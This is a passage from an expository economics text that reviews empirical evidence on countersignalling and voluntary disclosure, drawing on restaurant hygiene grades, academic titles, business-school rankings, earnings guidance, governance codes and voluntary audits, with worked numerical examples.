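Only the upscale items in the second study show a rise and then a fall, and the fall is about four percentage points. In the first study, the people who knew least about fashion chose downscale items least often, so the experts' choices did not resemble theirs. In the second, the experts avoided plainly cheap goods as much as the middle group did and moved to the mixed items instead. When 1,089 people rated party menus, those of high social status liked a menu with dishes such as truffle macaroni cheese more than others did, but they also liked the conventional highbrow menu more.

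Bellezza and Berger also ran a signalling game in which 210 participants played "highs" in a society where people show their rank by the shape and colour of their watches. Highs wore yellow triangles, middles red squares and lows blue pentagons. Participants earned $1 if observers would recognise them as highs. In the first round, 95% chose the yellow triangle. The researchers then announced that middles had begun to copy it, and only 61% chose it again. The most popular alternative was a yellow pentagon, which combined the highs' colour with the lows' shape. Its share rose from 1% to 15%.

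A further experiment with 211 participants varied the number of features the watches had. After the same announcement, 17.1% chose a watch with some low-status feature when the features were shape and colour, but only 1.9% did when shape was the only feature. This agrees with the theory on one point, that high types won't imitate low types if receivers have no other way to tell them apart.

But the second feature is not side information in the theory's sense, because the wearer chooses it and knows what it is. A yellow pentagon also differs from anything the lows wear, so highs who choose it separate from both groups instead of pooling with one. Bellezza and Berger argue that middles would avoid such a combination because they are more afraid of looking low. The game could not test this, since every participant played a high. A middle could pick the yellow pentagon as easily as a high could,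 so under the theory, middles would start wearing it if it earned more than a red square.

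## Records of voluntary disclosure: restaurants, academics and companies

The shoppers and professors in the consumer studies were fictional, so nobody could check whether those who held back really were the best. Public records sometimes allow that check, because a hygiene inspection or a set of company accounts measures quality separately from what the restaurant or company chooses to reveal. Researchers can compare quality with disclosure across thousands of cases, though they usually cannot see why anyone held back.

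### A hygiene grade that restaurants can decline

Inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, visit every restaurant about twice a year without warning. In October 2011 the county began offering letter grades from A to D. Before each inspection, the inspector asks the manager whether she wants a grade. If she does, the county posts it on its website and gives her a card, which she doesn't have to display. If she declines, the website shows "not participating" instead of a grade.

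A restaurant that declines a grade hides very little, because the county still posts its full list of violations and the chart for converting them into a grade. A diner can work out the missing grade with one more click and some arithmetic. Accepting a grade costs no money, and the restaurant cannot fake it. These are close to the conditions under which theory predicts that all but the worst restaurants will disclose their grades.

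Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the county's records up to March 2013 and calculated the grades that restaurants would have received when they declined grading. Of about 65,000 routine inspections, 58% led to a posted grade, and almost half of the declined grades would have been As. Managers accepted grading in 66% of the inspections that merited an A, 49% that merited a B and 30% that merited a C or D.

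Ordinary signalling can explain that decline from A to D if disclosure takes a little effort. For example, the manager may be out when the inspector calls, and the staff may default to no grade. But the pattern reverses among the As. An A allows no serious violations and up to three minor ones. Bederson and colleagues split each grade at the median score of the restaurants that had posted it. For the As that median was zero, so the better half had no violations. The table shows how many restaurants accepted a grade at their latest inspection.

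| Grade earned | Better half | Worse half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 67% |
| B | 47% | 42% |
| C or D | 30% | 23% |

Bederson and colleagues treat the flawless As as high types, the other As as medium types and the better Bs as low types. The Bs have a reason to disclose because it distinguishes them from the Cs and Ds, so the researchers describe the pattern as a mixture of signalling and countersignalling.

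However, most flawless restaurants still accepted the grade, and did so more often than B restaurants, whereas in the three-type model high types do exactly what low types do. The difference in hygiene is also tiny. At their latest inspection, A restaurants that had accepted a grade averaged 0.32 minor violations, and those that had declined averaged 0.27.

### Whether managers could see the result coming

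Managers choose before the inspection, so they must act on the grade they expect, which they can predict fairly well. A restaurant that earned an A last time has a 73% chance of another A, compared with 47% for one that earned a B. Lasting differences between restaurants account for 63% of the variation in grades.

To countersignal, though, a manager would have to predict more precisely whether the inspector will find no violations or one to three minor ones. The inspection histories give only modest support for the idea that managers can do this. Restaurants in the A range that declined a grade had slightly fewer minor violations in the past, but their overall past scores were not significantly better.

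The previous inspection provides a more convincing check because the manager already knows its result. Restaurants that had been flawless last time were 2 percentage points less likely to accept a grade than those that had earned a slightly flawed A, even after the researchers allowed for the current result. The difference is small, but fear of an unexpected bad grade can't explain it.

### What the regressions rule out

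Bederson and colleagues estimated how a restaurant's chance of accepting a grade varied with the half-grade it earned, using one inspection for each of up to 19,719 restaurants. All their main regressions control for the date, whether the restaurant belonged to a chain, whether it was listed on the review site Yelp, and whether it was inspected in the scheme's first three months. The table gives the better half's acceptance rate minus the worse half's, in percentage points, calculated from the published coefficients.

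| Further controls | Among As | Among Bs |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.0 | +4.5 |
| Average and variability of past scores | −4.6 | +2.7 |
| Past scores and local competition | −2.6 | +2.5 |
| Past scores and previous grade | −4.9 | +3.0 |
| Past scores and whether the last posted grade was an A | −3.3 | +4.5 |
| Half-grade at the previous inspection | −4.7 | +3.2 |

The reversal among the As is statistically significant in every row. The controls also bear on several simpler explanations.

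The variability of a restaurant's past scores made little difference to whether it accepted, and in some regressions restaurants with erratic scores accepted slightly more often. If managers declined because they were unsure of the result, those restaurants should have declined most often.

Restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were 41 percentage points more likely to accept a grade again. This counts against two other reasons a manager might decline. She may worry that if she posts an A now, customers will become suspicious when she posts nothing next year, or she may prefer to rely on the A she already has. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a manager who likes grades for any reason will keep accepting them. When the researchers controlled for both the previous decision and the previous grade, the reversal was significant only at the 10% level.

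Attention clearly matters. Restaurants inspected in the scheme's first three months, when the local news was covering it, were still about 6 percentage points more likely than others to accept a grade at their latest inspection. Inattentive diners could explain why many restaurants don't accept a grade, but not why flawless restaurants accept one less often than slightly flawed ones.

Controlling for competition reduces the gap most, from 4.6 points to 2.6. Restaurants disclosed less if they had many competitors in the same postal district or if those competitors had poor records, so part of the reversal reflects where flawless restaurants are. The regressions also don't control for the inspector. A lenient inspector who offered grades half-heartedly would produce both spotless records and few posted grades, even if the restaurants weren't acting strategically.

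### The test with Yelp

Countersignalling also predicts that high types will hold back only if they can expect other evidence to favour them, a pattern that a lenient inspector would not obviously produce. To test this, Bederson and colleagues matched the inspections to Yelp's 2014 data and found listings for 42% of the restaurants. They called a restaurant popular if it had more than 60 reviews and well reviewed if it averaged at least four stars out of five.

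The next table again gives the better half's rate minus the worse half's, calculated from the coefficients. The last three rows cover only restaurants listed on Yelp.

| Yelp feature | As without it | As with it | Bs without it | Bs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0 | −11.5 | −0.6 | +7.0 |
| Popular | −3.0 | −30.1 | +8.2 | +6.6 |
| Well reviewed | −1.8 | −17.5 | +4.2 | +12.7 |
| Expensive | −10.4 | −8.4 | +8.0 | +9.1 |

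The reversal is very large among popular restaurants and disappears among those without a Yelp listing. High prices make no significant difference, perhaps because diners don't take them as a sign of quality. Among the B restaurants, favourable outside information never makes the better half disclose less than the worse half.

Popular flawless restaurants were about 22 percentage points less likely to accept a grade than unpopular ones, but popular restaurants with a slightly flawed A were about 5 points more likely to accept one than unpopular restaurants with the same result. This is the strongest evidence in the study, and it also counts against thrift as an explanation. If popular restaurants declined grades only because diners already trusted them, popularity should discourage disclosure whatever their results.

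The kind of food a restaurant serves could also explain this pattern, since the regressions control for chains but not for food type. Popular places with flawless records may include many cafés and bars that do little cooking, where customers don't worry about hygiene, while those with minor violations may run more complicated kitchens and have more reason to reassure customers.

### What the owner knows and what diners infer

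In the theory, a sender must not know what the side information contains. But a restaurant owner and her customers can both look up the restaurant's Yelp rating, which would make this an ordinary disclosure game.

Bederson and colleagues reply that the owner does not know her future reviews, and that a flawless restaurant can be more confident about them. But a diner choosing a restaurant mostly reads existing reviews. Better side information may be what each diner has heard, since the owner can't know who has read which review or talked to which friend. In that case, the Yelp rating is a rough guide to how many diners have heard good things. It also mostly reflects food and service, and its correlation with the hygiene half-grades is only 0.17.

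With evidence this weak, silence looks like a poor choice for a flawless restaurant. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about 72% of the well-reviewed restaurants that declined a grade would have earned an A and 28% a B, leaving out the few Cs and Ds. On the researchers' scale, which counts a serious violation as four minor ones, these restaurants would average about 2 points, compared with 0.3 for those that posted an A. A diner who knew these figures and cared only about hygiene would prefer the posted A.

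Staying silent about its hygiene grade could still help a restaurant if diners had much better evidence than Yelp stars, or if they took the grade as a sign of something besides hygiene. A fashionable restaurant that advertised its clean kitchen might seem to have little else to offer. Silence might also prompt some diners to look up the inspection record, where a flawless restaurant looks better than its A grade would suggest. This would resemble Mayzlin and Shin's vague advertisement, which invites consumers to search.

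There is no evidence for any of these possibilities, because the study has no data on diners' beliefs or restaurants' sales. Bederson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether diners understand a countersignal, and cite the laboratory finding that receivers often trust silence too much. They also can't say why a third of the A-grade restaurants with slight flaws decline a free grade. If their managers decline for reasons outside the theory, some managers of flawless restaurants may do so too.

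The records also cover only online grades. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood, and 21 of them had accepted an online grade. Only seven displayed the card inside, and all seven had an A. Most diners probably see the door before the county's website, so the study may have missed the more important decision, which is whether to display the card at the restaurant.

### Economists who leave out their titles

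Harbaugh and To collected a smaller set of records to illustrate their theory that boasting can look bad. In the summer of 2004 they listed economists with PhDs and tenure-track posts at 26 state universities in California. They called them at odd hours and on holidays to hear their voicemail greetings, and looked up a syllabus on each person's web page. They counted "Dr", "Professor" and "PhD" as titles.

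| | Universities with a doctoral programme in economics | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Title in voicemail greeting | 6 of 128 (5%) | 33 of 121 (27%) |
| Title on syllabus | 1 of 124 (1%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |

Their theory predicts that people are less likely to mention good news when others already expect it. About 98% of the teachers at the doctoral universities had a PhD or the highest degree in their field. At the other universities, the figures were about 80% for full-time teachers and 25% for part-time ones, or roughly 55% overall. Students therefore learn almost nothing from a teacher's title at a doctoral university, but a good deal at the others.

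That also weakens the comparison. If a title tells students almost nothing, a busy professor may leave it out to save effort. Only Harbaugh and To's theory implies that using it would lower students' opinion of her, and nobody asked students whether it would. Some faculty replaced "professor" with "instructor" on their syllabi, which saves no effort and suggests that they were avoiding the title, though an egalitarian who dislikes titles might do the same.

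Local custom is another explanation. Harbaugh and To chose one subject in one state to limit differences in custom, but research universities may have different habits from teaching universities, and new staff may copy their colleagues' greetings. If so, the 249 greetings would be closer to 26 independent observations, one per department, and the reported *t*-statistics of about 5 for voicemail and 7 for syllabi would overstate the evidence. Custom and the theory can both be true, however, since a custom may be the equilibrium a group has settled on.

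Harbaugh and To report that an earlier version of the paper found that women and younger academics used titles more often. Harbaugh and To had predicted this because both groups are less represented among faculty, so students may be less sure of their qualifications. Thrift could still explain the difference if it holds within departments, but custom couldn't easily explain it.

At best, these data are more relevant to universal silence than to countersignalling. Everybody in the sample had a PhD, and the researchers had no measure of how good each economist was, so the counts cannot show whether the best members of a department are the ones who leave out their titles.

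### Business schools that everyone has heard of

A survey of business schools does find that those in the middle of the rankings disclose more than those at either end. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the websites of 240 American MBA programmes for mentions of their rankings in five well-known publications. Schools ranked 26 to 50 by *U.S. News* were 66 percentage points more likely to mention a ranking than schools in the top ten. Schools ranked below 75 or not at all were just over 30 points more likely to do so than the top ten.

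The ordinary explanation is strong here. The rankings are public, and most applicants to business school can name several of the top ten. The best schools don't need to mention their rank and the worst have little to boast about, so mid-ranked schools do most of the advertising. Luca and Smith also find that schools that appear more often in the *New York Times* disclose less, which fits countersignalling and fame equally well. Disclosure that peaks among mid-ranked schools is therefore not enough to identify countersignalling, because these two familiar motives can together produce the same pattern.

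Business schools' use of the Princeton Review's unranked list of about 300 good schools is closer to the theory. None of the top 50 schools mentioned being on the list, while 30% of the unranked schools did. A top school that advertised its place would group itself with much weaker schools, as an instructor in Harbaugh and To's model does when she mentions an easily earned certificate. But the top 50 also had better rankings they could advertise instead.

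### Companies that give no earnings guidance

Many listed companies issue *earnings guidance*, a forecast of their own profits. Investors usually value a company less if it stops. But Google announced before it went public in 2004 that it would not give guidance, and Costco and Berkshire Hathaway don't give it either.

Aghamolla, Corona and Zheng (2019), in *No Reliance on Guidance*, looked for a wider pattern in company records from 1995 to 2010. They sorted each company's results for each year into 20 groups by return on assets, a measure of profitability, and calculated the share of each group that had issued guidance. The share was highest in the middle groups and lower at both ends, though more of the companies that issued no guidance were weak than strong.

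Their model explains this by assuming that abler managers tend both to earn more and to forecast more accurately. A manager decides whether to give guidance before she knows her forecast, because otherwise those with good forecasts would reveal them and unravelling would begin. Later the company must publish its earnings, so investors can see how well it did and how accurate any forecast was.

In a hypothetical example, a company is worth 100 with a high-ability manager, 60 with a medium one and nothing with a low one, and high and low types are equally common. Medium types' forecasts always land within 2 cents of actual earnings per share, and high types' forecasts are at least as close. Low types' forecasts are equally likely to miss by any amount up to 8 cents, so they land within 2 cents a quarter of the time. Investors expect only medium types to forecast, and assume that anyone who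 misses by more than 2 cents is a low type.

| Manager | Chance of good earnings | Expected value if silent | Expected value if she forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 50% | 50 | 60 |
| High | 90% | 82 | 60 |

Investors value a silent company at 90 after good earnings and 10 after bad ones, which gives the third column. A high type can rely on its earnings to distinguish it from the low types, and investors would only take it for a medium type if it forecast. A medium type can't rely on its earnings in this way. A low type could forecast for free, but three times out of four an error in the forecast would expose it.

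The earnings report therefore serves the same purpose as the reference in the job interview. The main difference from the model of Feltovich and colleagues is that the signal costs nothing to send, so single crossing does not apply. Low types stay quiet because a forecast would create further evidence against them.

In the example, every manager can choose whether to forecast, but Aghamolla and colleagues also allow for companies whose boards require guidance. If there are any such companies, either all the managers who can choose issue forecasts or only the medium types do. Countersignalling requires low types to be much worse forecasters than medium types. It also requires high types not to be much better than medium types, because otherwise an exceptionally accurate forecast would be the best way to stand out.

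### Other reasons to stop forecasting

Aghamolla and colleagues present the graph of guidance against profitability as a starting point, not a test of their model. It measures profitability by return on assets, which is calculated from published earnings. In the model, those earnings are the investors' side information, not the manager's private ability, so a mediocre manager who has a lucky year moves to the right of the graph. The graph also does not adjust for a company's size or the number of analysts who follow it.

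Cao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Does Company Reputation Matter for Voluntary Disclosure Quality?*, do control for such differences and find nearly the opposite. They studied 13,565 annual records of large American companies from 1999 to 2018 and measured reputation by *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. Companies on the list were more likely to issue forecasts, and companies tended to start forecasting when they joined it and stop when they dropped off. A small number with the very highest reputations did withhold forecasts, but too few to change the overall relationship.

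The two findings can both be true, because reputation and current profitability are different. Cao and colleagues report that the 2021 published version of Aghamolla and colleagues' guidance study finds that, among companies with above-median results, guidance becomes less likely as performance rises. But if strong companies stay silent because investors will think well of them anyway, we would expect the most admired companies to be especially quiet, and most of them aren't.

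The kind of guidance admired companies give suggests why. They issue more forecasts that fall below analysts' expectations, but not significantly more that exceed them. A company may issue a forecast below expectations to prevent a disappointment later or to reduce the risk that shareholders will sue, rather than to boast.

Some famous companies also had a public reason to stop giving quarterly guidance. Investor groups had campaigned against it because they thought it made managers shortsighted, and according to Cao and colleagues, Coca-Cola and AT&T were among the companies that responded. Aghamolla and colleagues cite both as examples of successful companies that gave up guidance. *Management forecasts* (Dye and Sridharan, 2024) models a related problem, in which managers who have issued a forecast distort later operating decisions to make it come true. The model has no equilibrium in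 which every manager forecasts.

Aghamolla and colleagues make predictions that could help separate these explanations. The hump should be more pronounced in industries where earnings are hard to predict and managers have more control over policy. A campaign against short-term thinking would not obviously produce this difference between industries. Investors should also punish silence on average, because most silent companies are weak, but not when the comparison includes only medium and strong companies.

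### Looking for an outside change

In all these records, the senders who hold back differ from the others in many ways besides quality. Controls can account only for measured differences. A better approach is to find an event that changes the incentive to signal for reasons unrelated to the senders.

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) uses a 2003 trading scandal at American mutual funds. The scandal put pressure on the share prices of companies that the tainted funds owned, regardless of those companies' prospects. The signal is a cut in research spending that lets a company just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with more tainted owners were more likely to make such cuts, and those that did later performed better, which suggests that the cuts were a sign of strength rather than desperation.

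Among companies that beat the forecasts by a wide margin, those with more tainted owners were less likely to cut research. Thrift can explain why a company with excellent profits doesn't need to cut, but not obviously why it would cut less under more pressure. Such companies would cut less if they wanted to avoid being mistaken for ones that only just met the forecasts. However, the scandal changed how much companies had to gain from a higher share price, not what investors knew about them, so it does not directly test the role of side information.

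The spread of review sites could provide that test for restaurants. If a site reached some towns earlier than others, flawless restaurants in those towns should start declining grades sooner, while A-grade restaurants with slight flaws should keep accepting them. Researchers could test diners separately by showing them pairs of listings with the same good reviews, one with an A and one marked "not participating", and asking which kitchen they expect to be cleaner.

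## Compliance and non-compliance with rules as signals

Restaurants in Maricopa County can decline a hygiene grade without penalty, but breaking most rules carries some penalty, even if it is only disapproval, so observers may wonder why anyone would do it openly. A company that ignores a governance code might be badly run, or it might be run well enough not to need the code. When observers treat the choice as evidence of quality, visibly following a rule is called *conspicuous compliance*, and visibly declining to follow it is called *conspicuous non-compliance*.

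Non-compliance can work as a countersignal only if observers notice it and believe it is deliberate. As with any countersignal, they also need independent evidence that will probably favour strong firms but that middling firms cannot rely on. The penalty must also be small enough for strong firms to accept, and how small depends on how good the evidence is.

### Adding a fine to the job interview

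The following example extends the interview example for illustration and is not a result from Feltovich and colleagues. Suppose a law requires job applicants to prove that they had good grades and imposes a fine, *F*, on anyone who doesn't. Low types could comply only by forging a certificate. The interviewer still expects only medium types to comply, so he pays 700 to anyone who does and uses the reference to judge everyone else.

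With perfect references, a high type gets 900 − *F* by breaking the law, where *F* is the fine, and 700 by obeying it, so she breaks it if the fine is below 200. If a quarter of references for low and high types are wrong, breaking the law earns her 712.5 − *F* on average, so she complies if the fine is above 12.5. Low types pay the fine too, which gives them a stronger reason to forge a certificate.

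| Wrong references for low and high types | High types break the law if the fine is below | Low types won't forge if forging costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 + *F* |
| 10% | 110 | 210 + *F* |
| 25% | 12.5 | 112.5 + *F* |

As the fine rises, low types can therefore abandon the equilibrium before high types do. If references are perfect and forging costs 350, low types will forge once the fine exceeds 50, even though high types would pay up to 200 to stay apart from medium types.

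A small fine can also make countersignalling possible. Suppose that proving their grades costs medium types 80. Without a fine, they would keep 620 by complying and expect 650 by not complying, so they would ignore the law and high types could not stand out by doing the same. A fine of 40 reduces the 650 to 610, so medium types comply, while high types still prefer to pay the fine.

Even then, high types might comply along with medium types. In the version with perfect references, the Intuitive Criterion ruled out that outcome because a high type could raise her pay from 800 to 900 by keeping quiet. A fine above 100 would exceed that gain. If the fine is between 100 and 200, high types may or may not comply in equilibrium, and the criterion no longer rules out the conventional outcome, in which they do.

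Accidental breaches weaken the countersignal. If half of all applicants are medium types and one in five of these forgets to send the certificate, a good reference no longer proves that a silent applicant is a high type. With otherwise perfect references, the interviewer would pay such an applicant about 867 instead of 900, and high types would accept a fine of at most 167.

The calculations assume that the fine hurts everyone equally. If strong senders can bear it more easily, breaking the rule becomes an ordinary costly signal, as in the autonomy-based explanation of broken dress codes.

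### Honour and stigma

Visible compliance is credible evidence of quality if complying is too burdensome for weak senders. How much it reveals also depends on how many others comply. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) model people who differ in how much they care about doing the right thing. Everyone who cares more than a certain amount complies, and observers judge people only by whether they comply.

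The average quality of those who comply determines the *honour* of complying, and the average quality of those who don't determines the *stigma* of refusing. A person's reputational reason to comply is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by how much she cares about her reputation.

As an illustration, suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, with most people near 50 and the numbers falling steadily towards both ends.

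| Share who comply | Average quality of those who comply | Average quality of those who don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50.9 | 6.7 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2% | 93.3 | 49.1 | 44.2 |

When nearly everyone complies, complying barely raises a person's reputation above the general average of 50, but refusing damages it severely. Bénabou and Tirole call this kind of compliance "respectable" and give the example of not mistreating one's family. When hardly anyone complies, as with donating a kidney to a stranger, the act is "admirable" and refusing barely harms a person's reputation. Reputation matters least in between, where both choices are common and observers learn little from either.

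*Social Norms as Signals* (Eriksson, 2020) argues that signalling is unlikely to be the main reason people follow social norms, because most people follow them, so compliance has little value as a signal. The table supports half of this argument. A company can't gain much admiration by obeying a rule that 98% of companies obey, but it may still obey to avoid the stigma of joining the other 2%. That stigma would be weaker if many of the 2% had broken the rule by accident.

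There is some evidence that stigma fades as non-compliance spreads. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, where about 97% of people originally paid. An unpopular poll tax, in force from 1990 to 1993, pushed evasion up to about 15%. Evasion then fell slowly and was still above its old level in 2009. Councils where evasion had risen most remained less compliant than others. Besley and his co-authors attribute this to a weakened norm, though people who had learned how to avoid paying might have kept doing so out of habit.

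Penalties change what people can infer from compliance. A larger fine induces people who care less about doing right to comply, so compliance earns less honour and refusal carries more stigma. If a government knows more than its citizens about how many people comply, a heavy fine may also suggest that few would comply willingly. Bénabou and Tirole show that such a government may prefer a milder penalty, to convince people that the norm is strong.

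No one countersignals in this model, because observers have no evidence except the choice itself.

### Firms that do more than the law requires

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains how a company that goes beyond the rules can persuade a government to make them stricter, and why the company might want that.

Two firms can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. They know whether the extra cost is low or high, but the government doesn't. The clean technology always costs firm 1 less than firm 2. The government wants to require the clean technology only if the extra cost is low, and suspects that the cost is high. If firm 1 adopts the clean technology before it has to, the government may conclude that the extra cost is low and require both firms to use it. This raises firm 1's costs, but it raises firm 2's costs more.

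The table uses the numbers from one of Denicolò's examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 when both are dirty.

| Extra cost of clean technology | Firm 1's profit if only it is clean | Firm 1's profit if both are clean | Firm 2's profit if both are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 156 | 25 |
| High | 56 | 127 | 14 |

Firm 1 would like the stricter rule whether its extra cost is low or high, so the government can't rely on its claim that the cost is low. But adopting the clean technology early costs firm 1 nothing if the extra cost is low (zero in this example) and 44 if it is high. A high-cost firm that adopted early would gain only 27 in the later period. If the two periods matter equally, a high-cost firm won't adopt early, so the government can trust early adoption as a signal of low cost.

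If profits after regulation matter more than about 1.65 times as much as profits before it, perhaps because the rule will last a long time, a high-cost firm is tempted to bluff by adopting the clean technology early. In one equilibrium it does so some of the time. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm's cost is low, and will regulate only if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. A high-cost firm then bluffs a quarter of the time, so half of the early adopters are bluffing. If later profits matter twice as much as earlier ones, the government responds to early adoption by regulating about 82% of the time.

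Society can then end up with a rule that does more harm than good, a result Denicolò calls "over-overcompliance". In another equilibrium, which he considers less reasonable, neither type adopts early and the government never regulates.

This is ordinary signalling, since the firm that can comply most cheaply does the most. Denicolò points to the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and supported strict Californian fuel standards that the industry association opposed. In the mid-1980s DuPont likewise broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons and began lobbying for tighter limits on them. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power when the limits came in. Both companies had a motive that fits the model, but these cases don't show that regulators learned about costs from the companies' actions.

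Companies may also exceed the rules to prevent stricter ones. An article from Stanford GSB (2019) describes research in which firms regulate themselves to reduce support for new laws among citizens, activists and politicians. Firms with that aim should be disappointed when stricter rules follow, whereas Arco and DuPont had asked for such rules.

### Firms that hide how easily they could comply

A firm with low compliance costs may instead do no more than its competitors. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, study regulators who can treat firms differently. The Erb Institute's summary of their research, *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green”?*, mentions lower penalties, exemptions and less frequent inspections as examples of this flexibility. A firm that cleans up voluntarily makes new regulation less likely, but if regulation comes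 anyway, the regulator knows the firm can afford to do more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 45% chance of a new law if a green firm blends in and a 30% chance if it makes a large voluntary effort. Under the law, the regulator would demand measures costing 40 from a firm that looked ordinary and 100 from one known to have low costs. The expected cost of the law is then 18 if the firm blends in and 30 if it makes the voluntary effort, plus the cost of the effort itself. If the effort instead reduced the chance of a law to 10%, the expected cost of the law would be 10, and the effort would be worthwhile if it cost less than 8.

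In Denicolò's model, a low-cost firm reveals its costs because the government will then impose the same rule on its rival. In Lyon and Maxwell's, such a firm may hide them because the regulator can make special demands of it. The form of regulation can determine whether a low-cost firm does more than the rules require or hides its low costs.

A green firm that blends in hides its low costs so that the regulator will underestimate its ability to comply and not make stricter demands. This may look like countersignalling, since a strong firm is doing as little as a weak one, but a countersignaller does so to show confidence and wants receivers to recognise its quality. It depends on good independent evidence of that quality, whereas such evidence about the green firm's costs would defeat the purpose of hiding them.

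### Codes that let companies explain themselves

British listed companies can depart from provisions of the corporate governance code if they explain why. Because they are not fined for this, the "comply or explain" system seems a promising place to find strong companies that do not comply.

Arcot and Valentina Bruno studied 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350 share index between 1998 and 2004 (Arcot 2007, *Essays in Corporate Finance*). They read the companies' annual reports, recorded whether each company followed eight provisions of the code, and graded every explanation from 0 (none) to 5 (a genuine reason specific to the company). Of the resulting 1,282 annual records, 417 showed full compliance.

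In 55 records, the company had departed from the code and fully justified every departure. In another 442, it had given no explanation, or an uninformative one, for at least one departure. The table compares companies' return on assets in the following year, adjusted for industry, size, age, growth, debt and other differences.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
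| Every departure fully justified | All other companies | +2.6 |
| Every departure fully justified | Fully compliant companies | +2.5 |
| Every departure fully justified | Companies that always complied | +0.7 (not significant) |
| At least one departure poorly explained | All other companies | −1.3 |
| Became fully compliant during the study | Companies whose status didn't change | −2.2 |

These differences are fairly large, given that the average company earned 4.9 points more than its industry's median. Compliance alone did not predict performance. Arcot concludes that some companies have good reasons to depart from the code, and that forcing every company to follow it would be a mistake.

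The evidence for a special advantage is weaker than the first row suggests. Companies that complied throughout did about as well as those that justified their departures, and the difference between well-explained departures and all others was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). Profitable companies may simply feel freer to depart from the code. Arcot finds that earlier governance scores predicted later profits, while earlier profits did not predict later governance scores, but he acknowledges that companies might change their governance because they expect their results to change.

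The pattern also doesn't fit countersignalling. A company that gives a careful explanation looks different from one that gives none, so strong and weak companies don't send the same signal. Countersignallers would depart from the code without justifying themselves, but the companies that came closest to doing this performed worst.

Investors don't seem to have recognised the strong companies either. A portfolio of companies with fully justified departures returned 1.33% a month more than a portfolio of fully compliant ones, after allowing for standard risk factors. If investors had understood from the start that these companies were better, the share prices should already have reflected it. Arcot suggests that investors paid attention to compliance and ignored the explanations. But the first portfolio held fewer than ten companies a year on average, so a few lucky ones could have produced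 much of the gap.

Some companies comply just to end the argument. In its 2002 annual report, the publisher Pearson said it had not named a senior independent director because it was satisfied with how it already handled shareholders' complaints, but that it would appoint one anyway in view of the "appetite to formalise" such processes. If other companies gave in for the same reason, compliance would be a weaker sign of how well they were run.

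Ownership can also explain departures from the code. In a later study, *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, Arcot and Bruno find that companies with a dominant shareholder depart from the code more often but perform no worse. Many of the code's provisions help the board monitor managers, but a large shareholder may already monitor them. The company would then depart from the code because it doesn't need those provisions, rather than to impress anyone.

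The regulator still encourages companies to use this freedom. According to Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026), the regulator accepts in its updated guidance that companies can often show good governance without following every provision, but asks them to be open about any departure. This request makes it harder to use silence as a countersignal, because investors will expect a strong company to have a good explanation.

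### Audits that companies could drop

In 2004 Britain stopped requiring many small private companies to have their accounts audited. Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the change to separate the value of an audit from the value of choosing one. A company audited in both 2003 and 2004 gave lenders the same assurance about its accounts in each year, but lenders could infer something from its willingness to be audited only in 2004, when the audit was voluntary.

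Lennox reports in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for accountants in Singapore, that 3,440 of 5,139 companies (67%) kept the audit in the first year and the other 1,699 dropped it. Credit ratings improved for those that kept it, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy and in the companies themselves. Ratings fell for those that dropped it, but this is harder to interpret because lenders had both lost the audit and learned that the company didn't want one.

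In 2003, the companies that later dropped the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, while those that kept it paid £5,680. The difference remained after adjusting for company size and other factors. Lennox takes this as a sign that the companies that dropped the audit had wanted to spend as little as possible on it even when the law required it.

Orozco (2023), in *Voluntary Audit in Small Private Banks*, uses a similar idea to compare US banks that choose an audit with banks in states that require one. Both groups have audited accounts, but only the first can signal by choosing an audit.

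The British results are good evidence of conspicuous compliance. An audit costs money, a third of the companies declined it, and the rating agencies viewed the companies that had one more favourably. When every company had to have an audit, nobody could tell from it which companies would have chosen one.

None of these studies of governance codes or audits isolates countersignalling. Lennox and Pittman compared companies that kept the audit with those that dropped it, but the 1,699 could include a few very sound businesses, perhaps ones whose banks had known them for decades. To test for countersignalling, researchers would need a measure of each company's soundness that didn't depend on the audit. They would then have to show that the soundest companies dropped the audit more often than middling ones, and that lenders with good information of their own did not hold this against them.
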